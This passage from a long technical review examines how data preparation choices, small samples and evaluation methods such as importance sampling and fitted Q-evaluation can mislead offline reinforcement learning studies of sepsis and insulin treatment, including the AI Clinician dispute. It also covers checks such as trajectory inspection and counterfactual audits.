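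Confounding by severity is a less likely explanation, since it usually makes vasopressors look harmful. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues interpret the policy's higher doses as support for starting vasopressors early. In their American test data, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy. Early vasopressors may well help some patients, but we can't tell which ones from half a dozen examples per state.

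### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. The ICU-Sepsis benchmark uses 20, which lowered the best policy's simulated survival by eight percentage points. With 21 patients per treatment, chance can still affect the results, as the table above shows. The higher threshold also removes treatments that may be right for a small group of patients. A state with 226 visits can have at most ten actions with more than 20 examples each. Some states have no such action, so Choudhary and colleagues remove them from the model, which excludes the patients whom doctors treated in the most varied ways.

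Many algorithms are designed to choose among all 25 actions in every state, so the benchmark replaces a rare action with a random choice among the allowed ones. Choudhary and colleagues chose not to make rare actions lead to death, because the algorithms' scores would then have mostly reflected how well they learned to avoid that artificial penalty. Their solution is reasonable for a benchmark, but it gives a rare, dangerous dose the same average result as the allowed doses. Under a policy that chooses among all 25 actions at random, 78% of simulated patients survive, the same share as under the clinicians' policy. With the threshold at 5, 74% survive under the random policy and 77% under the clinicians' policy. An algorithm trained on the benchmark can therefore learn little about which treatments to avoid.

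Another approach, often called pessimism, penalizes uncertain estimates. One version ranks treatments by the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate itself. In the state that Ji and colleagues examined, the lower end is about 87% for usual care and 54% for the rare treatment, so usual care ranks higher. The drawback is that a rare treatment must do extremely well to be chosen. Even if every patient who received it survived, it would need 26 patients to rank above usual care.

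To measure uncertainty, Liu and colleagues relearned their values on 100 random resamples of the patients, then sorted treatments into accepted, rejected and never observed, so that a doctor sees a range of options instead of a single dose. But if all six patients given a rare treatment survived, any resample of those six contains only survivors. Although the estimates still vary somewhat because the next states' values vary, the method can treat a lucky record as a reliable one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that resampling cannot detect chance associations in the original data, and that valuing rare treatments accurately requires many examples. Adding a few imaginary patients with average outcomes to every treatment would help, but the result would then depend on the number added.

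Other methods keep the policy close to what doctors did, as Ji and colleagues suggest. The batch-constrained Q-learning that Sun and Tang use excludes any action whose estimated probability under the clinicians' policy is below a threshold. In the state with 632 visits, doctors chose the rare treatment 0.95% of the time, so a 1% threshold would exclude it. But a percentage threshold gives less protection in small states. With a 5% threshold, an action needs 32 examples in a state with 632 visits but only 2 in a state with 40, so it makes sense to also require a minimum number of patients.

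Among Sun and Tang's candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was small and fell as the sample size grew, as one would expect if the highest scores were due largely to luck. A policy constrained to stay close to what doctors do cannot correct a mistake that nearly all of them make. If almost nobody starts vasopressors early enough, the policy won't either. The constraint also depends on the estimate of what doctors did, which same-window pairing can distort.

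*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* applies a form of pessimism to the usual 25 actions and reports, among other measures, how often the policy agrees with clinicians. High agreement shows that the policy stays close to the treatments in the data, but a policy that copied clinicians exactly would score perfectly without improving care.

Tang and colleagues' policy returns every treatment whose value is close to the best, assuming that doctors will choose the worst treatment from each later set. With a margin of 5%, the policy offered more than one treatment in half of the states. Giving doctors this choice lowered the policy's estimated value from 92.2 to 89.7 by one method and from 91.6 to 84.3 by another.

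However, the margin is measured from the highest estimate, which may be high by chance. With rewards of ±100 and no discounting, a treatment that six out of six patients survived scores 100, while usual care, with 148 survivors out of 161, scores 84. A 5% margin would therefore exclude usual care. The policy also rated the highest doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that the patients concerned may have been too ill for treatment to matter, but small numbers or confounding could produce the same result.

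Using fewer dose levels would put more patients in each action. Three levels per drug would give 9 actions instead of 25, but the recommendations would be vaguer. Researchers could also print the number of patients next to each recommended dose, so that a doctor would know that the recommendation of 848 mL and the vasopressor is based on data from six patients.

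## Why retrospective evaluation can miss these errors

Before a learned policy is considered for use, researchers test it on patients they kept out of training. This shows whether the policy has only learned the peculiarities of its training patients, but it does not reveal errors in data preparation, because the same code prepares both groups' records. If the code includes a drug's effect in the patient state or records a death 12 days too early, it does so for the test patients too.

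The invented coin-toss trial from the discussion of same-window pairing shows how this affects a score. The drug cut mortality from 34% to 16%, but sorting the 1,000 patients by average pressure hid the effect. Suppose researchers use importance sampling on test patients with exactly these results to compare a policy of never giving the drug with a policy of always giving it.

Among the patients whose pressure recovered, only 100 of 500 were untreated, so each of them gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Among those whose pressure stayed low, 400 of 500 were untreated, and each gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Of these untreated patients, 10 died in the recovered group and 160 in the other. The estimated mortality without the drug is therefore

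(10 × 5 + 160 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 25%

The same calculation for always giving the drug is

(40 × 1.25 + 40 × 5) / 1,000 = 25%

| Preparation of the test data | Never treat | Always treat | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-window pairing | 25% | 25% | 320 |
| Pressure measured before treatment | 34% | 16% | 500 |

The evaluation finds no difference between two policies, although one of them leads to twice as many deaths. A small sample does not explain the error, because an effective sample size of 320 is large enough not to raise concern, and the estimate would still be 25% with a million patients. Unmeasured confounding does not explain it either, because a coin flip determined who got the drug.

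Researchers can reduce the problem of small samples by collecting more records or by evaluating policies that stay closer to what doctors did. Unmeasured confounding is harder to address because the missing information was never in the chart. Preparation errors leave out information that the chart did contain, and researchers can recover it only by preparing the data differently.

### What merged records cannot reveal

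Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove a general result of this kind for a single decision. They study data in which one record can stand for several patient histories. For each full history *h* and action *a*, the single-step importance-sampling weight is π(a|h) / β(a|h). The merged data are guaranteed to determine the policy's value only if all histories within a record have the same weight for each action. Otherwise, the policy can have different values under two scenarios that produce identical data, and collecting more data cannot distinguish them.

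Averaging blood pressure breaks this condition. In the earlier example, 1,000 windows had the same average pressure, but doctors gave a vasopressor in 40 of the 800 with steady pressure and in 180 of the 200 where it had briefly fallen. To evaluate a policy of always treating, each treated patient should have a weight of 20 if their pressure was steady and 1.1 if it fell. Of the 220 treated patients, 38 died, but the merged data do not show which group each death came from. Mortality from treating everyone could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if all 38 were patients whose pressure fell, to 76%, if all 38 had steady pressure. The true figure in the example is 8%, but an evaluator who ignored the merging would report 17%.

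Lee and colleagues also measured how much detail time windows remove from the data in HeartSteps, a study of phone messages that encourage physical activity. A later version of HeartSteps uses a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. They grouped step counts into windows and checked whether the grouped data still showed which side of this threshold a person was on. With 5-minute windows, they could not tell which side at 6.4 to 6.9% of 6,590 time points. With 30-minute windows, the share was 33 to 51%, depending on where the windows started. Adding the 40-minute total to the grouped data resolved every case.

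For sepsis, this suggests that keeping the measurement doctors acted on, such as the lowest blood pressure in a time window, could help more than narrowing all the windows. But researchers have to guess which measurements those are, because doctors don't follow one written threshold.

### A simulated trial with insulin

To measure the error in a retrospective evaluation, researchers need to try the policy and compare the result with the prediction. Few studies do this. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records, three tested them prospectively in people, and two tested them in simulators.

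Frost and colleagues therefore ran their own trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children). The patients came from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies of insulin algorithms. The researchers used 18 patients for training, 6 for choosing when to stop training and 6 for the final test.

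The simulator moves in steps of 10 minutes. At each decision, a policy sets the insulin rate based on the current glucose, the current insulin rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrate intake. The time until the next decision is random, from 10 minutes to 2 hours. An episode lasts 48 hours unless glucose becomes dangerously high or low. The reward favours normal glucose and includes a large penalty for ending early.

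In place of a doctor, the researchers trained a policy by letting it practise in the simulator. They stopped at a version with about 70 to 80% of its best performance, so that there was room for improvement. It produced 10 million transitions, which they prepared in several ways:

- The unprocessed data kept the actual decision times.
- The interpolated data treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, even when the insulin rate was simply continuing.
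- The windowed data averaged glucose and insulin over two or four hours, with shifted pairing.

They then trained three algorithms on each version. Behavioural cloning only imitates the recorded doses. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning search for better doses but stay close to the recorded ones. They trained each combination of algorithm and version 50 times and tested every resulting policy on each test patient for 30 episodes.

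| Training data | Result compared with the policy that produced the data | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | clearly better with both Q-learning methods | fairly accurate |
| Interpolated | slightly better with implicit Q-learning only | fairly accurate |
| 2-hour windows | no better | far too optimistic |
| 4-hour windows | worse with all three algorithms | far too optimistic |

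Policies trained on four-hour windows scored up to 60% lower than those trained on unprocessed data. Only training on unprocessed data consistently both increased the time patients spent in the target glucose range and reduced the number of episodes that ended early. Behavioural cloning did especially badly on windowed data, where almost every episode ended early. The pattern was much the same in a simple grid game.

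For the windowed policies, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times too high. Frost and colleagues compare the predictions with what the policies achieved in the abstract, but with the policy that produced the data in the results section. The practical meaning is similar, because the windowed policies at best matched that policy. A researcher with only the windowed records would have expected a large improvement and might have proposed a clinical trial.

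The error probably arises because the algorithm and the evaluation learn from the same distorted transitions. If misordered windows lead the algorithm to recommend less insulin for high glucose, they also lead fitted Q-evaluation to predict a good result. Interpolation also led to mostly poor policies, but it kept the readings and doses in their true order, and the evaluation predicted the poor results.

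This is the strongest evidence that data preparation can make an evaluation misleading. The dataset had ten million transitions, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the error, and the simulated clinician chose its doses from recorded variables. The same evaluation method worked on the unprocessed data.

The size of the effect in sepsis could differ considerably. The trial concerned insulin, whose effects show up in regular glucose readings, whereas most sepsis studies give a reward only at the end. The intervals between decisions were random regardless of the patient's condition, while real staff check unstable patients more often. Frost and colleagues also note that their simulator has few variables, so averaging may remove more useful information than it would from a full intensive-care record. They tested only model-free methods, which learn values or doses directly, and not the AI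 Clinician's approach of counting transitions.

The policies trained on four-hour windows were also tested on a different schedule, with decisions every 10 minutes or at irregular intervals of up to 2 hours. Some of their poor performance may therefore come from the change of schedule and not from distorted transitions. Running them every four hours on averaged readings would separate the two effects. The mismatch is realistic, since hospitals would probably also consult a sepsis policy at irregular times. But if the schedule is the cause, consulting the policy every four hours might be enough to fix the problem.

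### Why never treating scores well

Nobody has run a comparable trial in sepsis, but some of the retrospective scores for sepsis policies are clearly wrong. Gottesman and colleagues compared a learned policy, the clinicians' policy, random treatment and no treatment on MIMIC-III. No treatment scored highest under a form of weighted importance sampling.

As with Raghu's no-drug policy, the patients who counted towards the score were mostly less ill. Importance sampling should correct for this by giving extra weight to the few severely ill patients who went untreated. In an invented example of how this correction can fail, 900 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 100 are severely ill. Doctors leave half of the mild patients and 1 in 100 of the severe ones untreated. Mild patients have a 5% risk of death with or without treatment. Severe patients have a 40% risk with treatment and an 80% risk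 without it. Mortality under the doctors' care is 8.5%, and treating nobody would raise it to 12.5%.

If the state separates mild from severe patients, the one untreated severe patient has a weight of 100. The estimated mortality for never treating is 14.5% if that patient dies and 4.5% if they survive. More than a third of samples this size would contain no untreated severe patient, and the estimate would then be 5%. These errors come from the small sample, and with 100,000 patients the estimate would be close to 12.5%.

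But if the state merges the two groups, all untreated patients get the same weight. The estimated mortality is then 5.2%, which makes never treating look better than the doctors' care, and it would remain about 5.2% at any sample size.

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) corrected another fault in the standard sepsis variables that could have the same effect. The patient state included the fluid given in the current window, which is also part of the action. If the state shows that a patient got no fluid, the estimated probability of giving none is close to 1, however ill the patient is, so a severely ill patient who went untreated gets no extra weight. The fault matters less with k-means, where fluid is only one of 47 variables, than with a neural network that receives the fluid volume directly.

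Small samples were clearly a problem in the data Gottesman and colleagues used. Only 25 of 3,855 test patients had any weight in the evaluation of the learned policy, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps. States may also have been badly merged for the same test patients, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much each problem contributed.

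### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In the AI Clinician study, the no-drug policy also outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 repetitions. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or its evaluation.

Critics argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors chose a different treatment from the one the policy recommends, so a policy can avoid being penalized for difficult cases by recommending something the doctors didn't do. They also objected that the four-hour windows can make doctors appear to have given a vasopressor when blood pressure was normal. Since only about a third of the patients ever received a vasopressor, they were not surprised that a policy of doing nothing scored highly.

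Jeter and colleagues then tried to reproduce the method with one-hour windows on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Of these patients, 40% died. The best learned policy scored 40, equivalent to about 30% mortality, and the clinicians scored roughly 15 to 20. But in the one patient whose treatment they plotted, the policy recommended no treatment for several hours while the mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg.

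Komorowski and colleagues replied a month later. They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, so it cannot be compared with the other scores. But they argued that the same bias did not favour the AI Clinician, because its policy gives vasopressors more often than doctors do. The doctors' treatment was closer to giving no drugs, yet it had the lowest score. They added that a strong bias towards healthy patients would make the AI Clinician mostly recommend no treatment.

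They also rejected the reproduction, which used a different model and left out everyone who had not received both drugs. Leaving those patients out removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. They dismissed the plotted patient as a single, possibly unusual case. The patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than 10 hours with little increase in vasopressors, so the record may have omitted an important circumstance. They partly conceded the point about window width, calling four hours "quite coarse".

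Komorowski and colleagues are right that the reproduction is weak evidence about the original policy, because it changed the patients, the window width and the model together. Their defence of the score is weaker, because a bias towards healthy patients could inflate the score without making the recommended doses low. The AI Clinician's doses come from policy iteration, which does not use importance weights. Researchers use the weights afterwards to score the 500 candidate policies and choose the best. Jeter and colleagues make a related mistake when they claim that importance sampling caused the policy to avoid treating very sick patients.

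The argument depends on which patients determined the AI Clinician's score, but neither side reports their number, severity or length of stay. The closest evidence comes from Gottesman and colleagues, who counted 25 such patients for a learned policy that, like the AI Clinician, used 750 clusters and 25 actions. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-authored that study.

The AI Clinician's other supporting evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the same difference in dose for a policy of random treatment and a policy of no treatment, and found the same U-shaped curve. For vasopressors, the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable. Part of the reason is that sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so survivors' doses tend to be closer to zero, which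 makes a policy of giving nothing look good.

Because the dose levels are quartiles, the typical doses in all but the highest level are tiny on the scale of the graph, and most recommendations look almost like no treatment. This choice, made during data preparation, helps make good and bad policies hard to distinguish. Komorowski and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that these graphs average each patient's differences from the recommended dose, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

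### Other estimators on the same data

Estimating a policy's value from the learned model avoids importance weights but can greatly overstate that value. Gottesman and colleagues estimated a value of about 70 this way, with a discount factor of 0.95. By their rule of thumb, a value that high would require no deaths and stays of about 7 steps instead of 13. Doubly robust methods, which combine a model with importance weights, retain some of this overestimation. In the same study, the learned policy appeared better than clinicians under a doubly robust method but not under weighted importance sampling without the model.

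*EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates sepsis policies with both importance sampling and a learned simulator, and acknowledges the weaknesses of each. Using two methods is useful because if their estimates disagree, at least one is wrong. But if both methods rely on records with the same timing error, their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

Retrospective evaluation methods often disagree. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data and found that the results depended heavily on the evaluation method and on how they had defined the problem. In some cases, random treatment scored higher than reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 thesis, found that weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation gave widely varying results, with overlapping confidence intervals.

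Confidence intervals do not account for preparation errors either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) evaluates a policy on 6,928 held-out MIMIC-IV patients and calculates the interval from 10,000 random resamples. Every resample comes from the same prepared data, so the interval would be just as narrow if the preparation had moved every dose into the wrong time window.

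Studies of evaluation methods can have the same problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) removes some rewards from MIMIC-III sepsis data and tests how well its method estimates a policy's value without them. It compares the estimates with a reference value, which comes from fitted Q-evaluation on Raghu and colleagues' four-hour data with all rewards included. A close match shows that the method handles missing rewards well, but the reference value may be far from what would happen to patients treated under the policy.

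Evaluations can also reward a policy for copying something harmful. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* reports fitted Q-evaluation and the average squared difference between recommended and recorded doses. If doctors stopped vasopressors because a patient had moved to comfort care, a policy that also stops them matches the recorded dose exactly. The squared difference cannot distinguish copying that decision from learning when a recovering patient no longer needs the drug.

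### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

The largest recent test of an apparent gain is *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), which studied 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry, with one decision during acute care and one at discharge. The actions were six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin. The final reward depended on the patient's disability three months later.

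Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the learned policy's advantage over doctors at 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the estimate to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a common check for unmeasured confounding, the E-value, which estimates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for the result.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the outcome. In a fair comparison, this should change both policies' values equally, because the prediction is the same whichever treatment follows. But the advantage fell to 0.0033, and to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) when the early-deterioration penalty was included and corrected in the same way. With disability after one year as the outcome, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee concludes that what looked like an effect of treatment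 was a difference in how ill patients were at the start.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The corrected three-month reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which may account for part of the fall. The correction could also have removed some real treatment benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's conservative estimate. The p-values come from 15 runs on overlapping groups of patients, so they overstate the certainty of the result. Even the largest three-month advantage was equivalent to 0.06 points on a seven-level disability scale, far below the one point that Rhee treats as clinically important.

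Importance sampling was not a usable alternative because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients. Rhee therefore considers fitted Q-evaluation the least problematic method for these data and makes it the first step of a checklist for such studies. Rhee also notes that the AI Clinician study did not report it. But on the insulin data with four-hour windows, fitted Q-evaluation predicted large gains for policies that did worse than the policy that produced the data.

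## How to detect a bias that comes from data preparation

To detect an error in data preparation, researchers have to compare the prepared data, or the policy learned from them, with something that did not go through the same code. They can use clinical notes, the original timestamps, treatment guidelines or a simulator with known answers. Ji and colleagues rely on the notes in trajectory inspection, a method they developed to involve doctors in the design of these studies.

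### Reading simulated stays beside clinical notes

The method has four steps:

1. Researchers select patients for whom the recommended treatment or the predicted outcome looks surprising.
2. For each patient, they simulate several roll-outs under the learned policy, starting from a state the patient was really in.
3. A doctor reads the roll-outs beside the patient's measurements and notes and points out anything implausible.
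4. The researchers test each suspicion on the whole dataset, correct the study design if necessary and start again.

Ji and colleagues looked for surprising treatments by listing the states in which doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 1% of the time. They found fifteen, including the one in which doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid without a vasopressor and the policy recommends 848 mL with one. To look for surprising outcomes, they ran five roll-outs from the first state of every stay in the test set and compared the simulated rewards with the real ones. They chose the starting state of a patient who had died but who survived in all five roll-outs.

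The surprising treatment was for the woman recovering from bypass surgery. Her doctors had started fluids and vasopressors about 8 hours into her intensive-care stay, and at around 12 hours the radiology notes mentioned signs of fluid in her lungs. By hour 20, when the roll-outs begin, the doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both treatments. She soon came off sedation and the ventilator, and her doctors used diuretics to remove excess fluid. The policy instead restarted both treatments at larger doses, although she had no clear need for blood pressure support. Ji and colleagues point out that this would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs.

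Her simulated blood pressure also responded oddly to vasopressors, which work within half an hour. Her pressure barely changed in the window after a dose in the roll-outs, while it rose in the real record. One simulated patient received a high dose between hours 32 and 36, but the pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44. Same-window pairing could contribute to this. The roll-outs also show only the median blood pressure of each cluster, which hides small changes. Ji and colleagues did not investigate the cause further.

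Surprisingly, the man with lung cancer survived in every roll-out on small amounts of fluid and vasopressor, which could not have treated the cancer. In the hospital, he had collapsed, and his doctors ruled out a heart attack and found a large amount of fluid around his right lung. They drained more than a litre through a chest tube, his condition improved quickly, and from hour 44 they gradually reduced his vasopressors. He still had the tumour, and he died after the move to comfort care.

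Checking the whole dataset for these oddities showed that simulated stays generally ended too early, that the policy often chose rare high doses, and that simulated patients often left while on vasopressors. The first check led to the discovery of the false endings. Two other suspicions remain untested: that the state lacks important diagnoses, and that survival was the wrong goal for a patient whose doctors were already considering comfort care.

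Choosing extreme cases has a drawback, because even a perfect model produces some. Suppose 85% of patients in a starting state survive, and the model predicts exactly that. The chance that a patient dies while all five roll-outs survive is

0.15 × 0.85⁵ = 7%

A search through 4,000 stays would find about 270 such patients. Ji and colleagues averaged the differences over all stays with the same starting state, but this helps little where only one or two stays share that state. The lung cancer case is convincing because of the notes, not the five roll-outs in which the patient survived.

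Reviewing only extreme cases doesn't show how common a flaw is, so researchers could also review some randomly chosen stays. If a flaw affects 5% of stays, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one affected stay, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Reading the notes could also reveal doses missing from the structured data.

The method requires a doctor's time, access to the notes and a model that can simulate patients. Q-learning and similar methods do not produce such a model. Researchers can fit one separately, but an implausible roll-out might then result from the added model rather than the policy. The reviewing doctor also knows how the real stay ended, which can make a different ending seem less plausible than it was at the time.

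Skipping these checks would be risky because doctors may not reject bad recommendations at the bedside. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians six written sepsis cases with AI information in one of three designs. The information did not significantly change the quality of their decisions, but it moved those decisions towards the AI's advice.

### Comparing the model with its own records

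The easiest computational check is to simulate stays under the clinicians' own policy and compare them with the recorded stays. The whole distribution of lengths should match. Comparing only the average length is not enough, because it matches almost automatically. The share of patients who die or leave on vasopressors should also match at each length. The simulation should stop at the same length limit as the records.

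This check is good at finding errors in timing, such as the drift towards discharge, but it misses errors that the model reproduces. For example, if the preparation has hidden a drug's effect, simulated patients will not respond to the drug either, so the simulated stays will match the prepared ones.

A more specific check is to compare predicted and observed endings at each step, as Ji and colleagues did to trace the false endings. This shows where in the stay the model goes wrong. But a model that includes elapsed time could pass this check by correctly predicting that every remaining stay "ends" at step 20. To catch that, researchers need to compare the endings with the discharge times in the original database.

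Another quick check is to give the model the wrong doses and see whether its predictions get worse. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park and colleagues replaced the real doses in their test data with zeros or with other patients' doses. The typical error in predicting changes in severity changed by less than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the three severity scores and by less than 0.1 for the third, SOFA. If a model predicts equally well with the wrong doses, there is little reason to trust its estimates of what a different dose would do.

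The result does not show why the doses made so little difference. The variation in doctors' doses may have little effect on severity. Models trained on the doses without the state gave similar results, so Park and colleagues infer that the doses and the state contain much the same information. They also suspect that filling in missing values made patients look more alike than they were. Researchers could repeat the check on data prepared differently. If the real doses then improve the predictions, the original preparation probably removed useful information. An improvement from the real doses does not prove that the data are good, however, because doses also improve predictions when they only reflect how worried the doctors were.

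### Checking the original times

A short program can compare the time of the latest measurement in the state with the time the treatment began, for each row of the prepared data. If the measurement came later, the state may contain the treatment's effect. Pairing a state with the treatment from the same time window fails this test whenever staff start a drug partway through the window and then take another reading.

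Shifted pairing always passes, although it can make the response to a reading look like its cause. To detect this error, researchers need to count how often a reading and the response to it fall in the same window, as Frost and colleagues did for insulin. This is harder for vasopressors because monitors measure blood pressure continuously, so one episode of low pressure produces many low readings. Frost and colleagues had the same problem with their diabetes simulator, which gives a glucose value every 10 minutes. They counted only the first reading outside the normal range and paired it with the next dose change within two hours. In sepsis, researchers could pair the first pressure below 65 mmHg with the next increase in vasopressors.

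The same program can count abnormal readings hidden by a normal average and windows that combine several dose changes. Researchers can do this before training a policy. The counts require accurate timestamps and cannot be made from the finished trajectories alone. They also do not show how much the recommendations would change. For insulin, Frost and Harris provide template experiments and ready-to-use data with the original decision times, so others can measure what their own windows would remove.

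### Did doctors treat the patients in a state alike?

A related check is whether doctors treated patients in the same prepared state alike, whatever else their charts showed. Lee and colleagues proved that all histories in a merged record need the same weight. A learned policy that uses only the prepared state treats everyone in that state alike, so the weights are equal only if doctors did too.

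Researchers can test whether the patient state leaves out information that doctors used by predicting the doctors' next dose from the state alone, then from the state and the original measurements. If adding the measurements improves the predictions for new patients, the state leaves out such information. This does not always cause bias, because the missing information may be unrelated to survival. The theorem also covers only a single decision, and the test cannot detect anything that was never in the chart.

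Lee and colleagues also give a formula for how much damage the merging can do. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the widest possible range of policy values that the merged data leave open is

Ω = min_c max_h Σₐ β(a|h) × |w(h,a) − cₐ|

where *h* is a patient's full history, w(h,a) is the correct weight for that history, and cₐ is a single weight that replaces it for everyone in the merged record.

In the earlier blood pressure example, doctors gave a vasopressor to 5% of patients with steady pressure and 90% of those whose pressure fell. For a policy of treating everyone, the correct weights are 20 and 1.1. The best single weight for both groups is about 2.1, which gives Ω = 0.89. The merged data could therefore leave the estimated mortality uncertain by up to 89 percentage points. Adding the lowest pressure to the record reduces this uncertainty to zero. The calculation doesn't use data on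 deaths, so researchers can choose which details to keep without being influenced by the results.

Keeping a few more categories can help a lot. In 24 tasks from a video-recommendation dataset, Lee and colleagues split each merged record into at most 64 categories and reduced the remaining uncertainty by a median of 93%. However, the guarantee for their method assumes equal treatment probabilities within each record, which is unlikely in sepsis.

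### Rebuilding the data under other rules

Most preparation rules have a reasonable alternative. For example, researchers can keep or exclude suspected comfort-care patients, record the highest or the average vasopressor dose, and require 5 or 20 examples of an action. They can rebuild the data with each alternative, retrain the policy and count the recommendations that change.

Sun and Tang's comparison of window widths is the best example in sepsis of how to test for this kind of bias, because they used the same patients and the same split into training and test sets for every width. But choosing policies required a minimum effective sample size, which they set by hand for each width (40, 60, 145 and 275 for one version). They acknowledge that this could skew the results, so it is better to fix such thresholds before seeing any scores.

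Counting the states whose recommended dose changes is straightforward only if both versions of the data preparation use the same states. Researchers can keep the same clusters when they change the cut-off rule, the filter on rare actions or the coding of doses, provided that the patients and measurements are the same. A new window width or method of filling in missing values requires new clusters, so state 116 in one version has no counterpart in the other. In that case, researchers can compare the doses that the two versions recommend for the same patients at the same times.

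The count also needs a baseline, because Gottesman and colleagues' policies changed greatly when only the starting centres of the clusters were changed. If 60% of recommendations differ between two rules, but 55% differ between two runs of the same rule, little of the difference can be attributed to the rule. The comparison is more informative if each version is run several times, with the same set of random starting values for both.

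The size of the changes matters too. Switching from 30 to 100 mL of fluid in 200 states is probably harmless, but starting a vasopressor in 20 states may not be. It therefore helps to report how many patients each change affects and how much the dose changes.

Six rules with two options each give 64 possible pipelines. Changing one rule at a time takes only seven builds but misses effects that depend on a combination of choices, such as a long cut-off that matters only with a low discount factor. Comparing the versions cannot establish which is right, and it misses errors common to all of them, such as those caused by a database that omits fluids given in the ambulance.

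### Planting a known effect

Simulated data can show which version is right because the researchers choose the true effect. They simulate patients minute by minute, have a simulated doctor treat them, and save the results as ordinary charts with irregular readings. They then use the usual preparation code to turn these charts into trajectories and check whether the learned model recovers the effect they chose.

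Real charts can serve for part of this test. Researchers can add an imaginary drug that does nothing, with a rule such as "usually give it soon after the blood pressure falls". Any effect that the pipeline then finds is false. Applied to the 1,000 windows from the blood pressure example, with the death rates of the untreated patients, the test would look like this:

| Pressure within the window | Deaths with the imaginary drug | Deaths without |
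|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 of 40 (5%) | 38 of 760 (5%) |
| Fell to 52 | 45 of 180 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| All windows together | 47 of 220 (21%) | 43 of 780 (6%) |

If a pipeline kept only the average blood pressure, a drug with no effect would appear to nearly quadruple mortality. Keeping the lowest pressure as well would remove this false difference. Shifted pairing would often make the drug appear to cause the fall in pressure that prompted doctors to give it.

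To detect the bias from same-window pairing, researchers need to plant a drug that raises blood pressure and lowers mortality, so they have to simulate the later readings as well. An inactive drug won't work because it has no effect that could leak into the state.

Researchers could use Choudhary and colleagues' ICU-Sepsis benchmark to test some of the other rules. They could generate complete stays from its tables, cut them at 10 steps, add false endings and relearn the transition probabilities. The original tables would be the correct answer, regardless of any biases in how they were made. But each step already stands for four hours, so the benchmark cannot be used to test window widths or pairing.

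Frost and colleagues' insulin trial tested more than the recovery of an effect, because the researchers could also run the learned policies on the simulated patients. Such a test can detect only the problems that the simulation includes. If no simulated patient moves to comfort care, the pipeline can pass the test and still handle comfort care badly.

### Clinical audits

Another test is to change selected measurements in patients' records and check whether the recommended dose responds as treatment guidelines imply. Ren and Liao call this a counterfactual clinical audit in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, which they presented in November 2026 at the annual symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA).

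One audit examined two policies trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates doctors and uses their earlier doses as input. HCT-RL leaves out those doses and combines imitation with estimates of each treatment's value. The main test held a patient's lactate at the same level for six consecutive windows and was repeated at 15 levels, from 2 standard deviations below average to 5 above. Treatment should increase with lactate, since guidelines use it to guide resuscitation. HCT-RL's treatment rose by about 10% over the range, while MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels before partly recovering.

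Ren and Liao describe the fall as a reduction in vasopressors, but their measure combines vasopressor and fluid doses, so it does not show which fell. The blood pressure audit is clearer because it measures vasopressors alone. It tests each policy with falling blood pressure, first alone and then with rising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the dose faster when all three signs worsened than when only blood pressure fell. MedDT responded almost the same way in both cases, and in MIMIC-IV patients it gave less of the drug when all three worsened.

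Another audit adds random noise to creatinine, which Ren and Liao consider irrelevant to these decisions. Over five training runs, MedDT's doses changed about twice as much as HCT-RL's. The test is doubtful because creatinine reflects kidney function, which a doctor might well consider before giving litres of fluid.

The usual scores did not reveal MedDT's failures. MedDT matched the doctors' doses more closely than HCT-RL did, with an average squared difference of 0.0098 compared with 0.0742. It also scored slightly higher in fitted Q-evaluation, at 65.3 compared with 63.4, although the reported margins of error just overlap.

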